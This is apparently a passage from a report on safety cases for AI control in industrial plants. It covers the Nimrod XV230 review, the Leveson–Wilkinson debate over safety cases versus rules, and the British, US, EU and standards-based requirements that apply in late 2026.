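A bad safety case can leave a fatal hazard in place, as happened with the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed this danger.

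The Royal Air Force's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the review passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The original manufacturers wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. When the case was signed off, about 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with. The review blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

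A plant could easily repeat these mistakes with an AI. The supplier writes the safety case because only the supplier understands the model. The document is too long for the shift team to read, and it doesn't mention that they drain the tank every Friday. After a year without accidents, everyone treats that record as proof that the system is safe, although the calculation above shows that one year is weak evidence.

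Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces keep them, but write them in-house, make them shorter, and give operators and maintenance staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed that idea and rejected it.

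*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She questioned them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and gave four objections in a later mailing-list message, *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). People arguing that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers share this confirmation bias. Regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might use. Checking cases also takes far more staff than many countries have. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Finally, nobody has shown that safety cases work better than detailed rules, and civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies on rules.

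Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate Britain's offshore industry after the Piper Alpha disaster, replies to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He finds no support for the statement in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He argues that a detailed rule has the same problem as a safety case, because it too rests on a promise that following it will make people safe. To counter confirmation bias, he proposes rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator. He also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regime improved the identification and control of hazards. The review reported that in some cases the assessment was the first time an organisation had examined its operations so systematically. Its findings on safety culture were mixed,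 and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

For AI, rigorous challenge may not be enough. In another message to the mailing list, Leveson argues that review won't help if engineers lack the methods to determine whether a system has met its goals. No accepted method can predict everything a language model will do, so even an excellent regulator couldn't confirm a claim that the model will always choose a sensible setpoint. A safety case that relied on the model's judgement would face this problem in full, but the vessel's case avoids most of it because it makes no such claim.

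The lack of proof that safety cases work is a fair criticism, and even researchers who work on the method accept it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the method's value poor. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but regard confirmation bias as a serious concern. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so it is more useful to ask where a safety case does better than the alternatives.

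A plant can use both arguments and rules. Wilkinson notes that many countries do, as Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended. For AI, a few fixed rules would be easy to inspect, such as barring AI accounts from safety systems and requiring a guard on every write path. The safety case would then only have to cover what the rules leave open, such as whether 70 to 90 °C is the right range. To counter confirmation bias, the plant can state in advance which result would disprove each claim, and ask someone who doesn't benefit from the project to look for it.

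### What the law requires in late 2026

Most of the law that governs AI in a plant applies to any hazardous equipment, whether or not it contains AI.

In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to submit a safety report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The operator must review the report at least every five years and before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Adding an AI that changes the setpoint of a hazardous vessel could well count as such a modification, though adding one that summarises shift notes probably would not. HSE, which helps to enforce the regulations, already expects a risk assessment before a learning system controls a process directly.

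Nuclear sites in Britain operate under licence conditions, enforced by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that require the operator to have arrangements for producing safety cases and for controlling any modification that may affect safety. Under British safety law, operators are also generally expected to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which could affect how much evidence a nuclear operator has to produce.

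The United States has no general requirement for a safety case in chemical plants. The federal process safety management standard requires a hazard analysis for covered processes and written procedures for managing changes to their technology, equipment and operation. For nuclear power stations, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes need prior approval, such as those that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. The rule applies to adding an AI like any other change to the plant. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so operators have to check the current text.

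The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI as such. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in some regulated products. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, although the Act doesn't require a safety case by name. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Chemical production isn't among the listed uses, so an AI that only optimises the example vessel's temperature might fall outside the high-risk category even though its errors could contribute to an explosion.

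International standards are binding only when a contract or regulation makes them so, but regulators often use them as a benchmark for good practice. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the three highest of its four reliability levels. An AI that changes setpoints is outside the safety system, so IEC 61511 affects it mainly by limiting how reliable a plant may assume its control system is.

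ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. It distinguishes among AI that performs a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough to have no effect. The vessel's agent probably belongs in the second group, because its commands can make the trip act more often. The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements that an assessor can check. A plant would have to follow them only if a regulator or a contract required it.

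Following the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The agencies warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. ONR, the NRC and their Canadian counterpart have also published non-binding principles for AI in nuclear applications. The legal duties above still apply, so an operator can't defend an unsafe vessel by saying it followed the advice.
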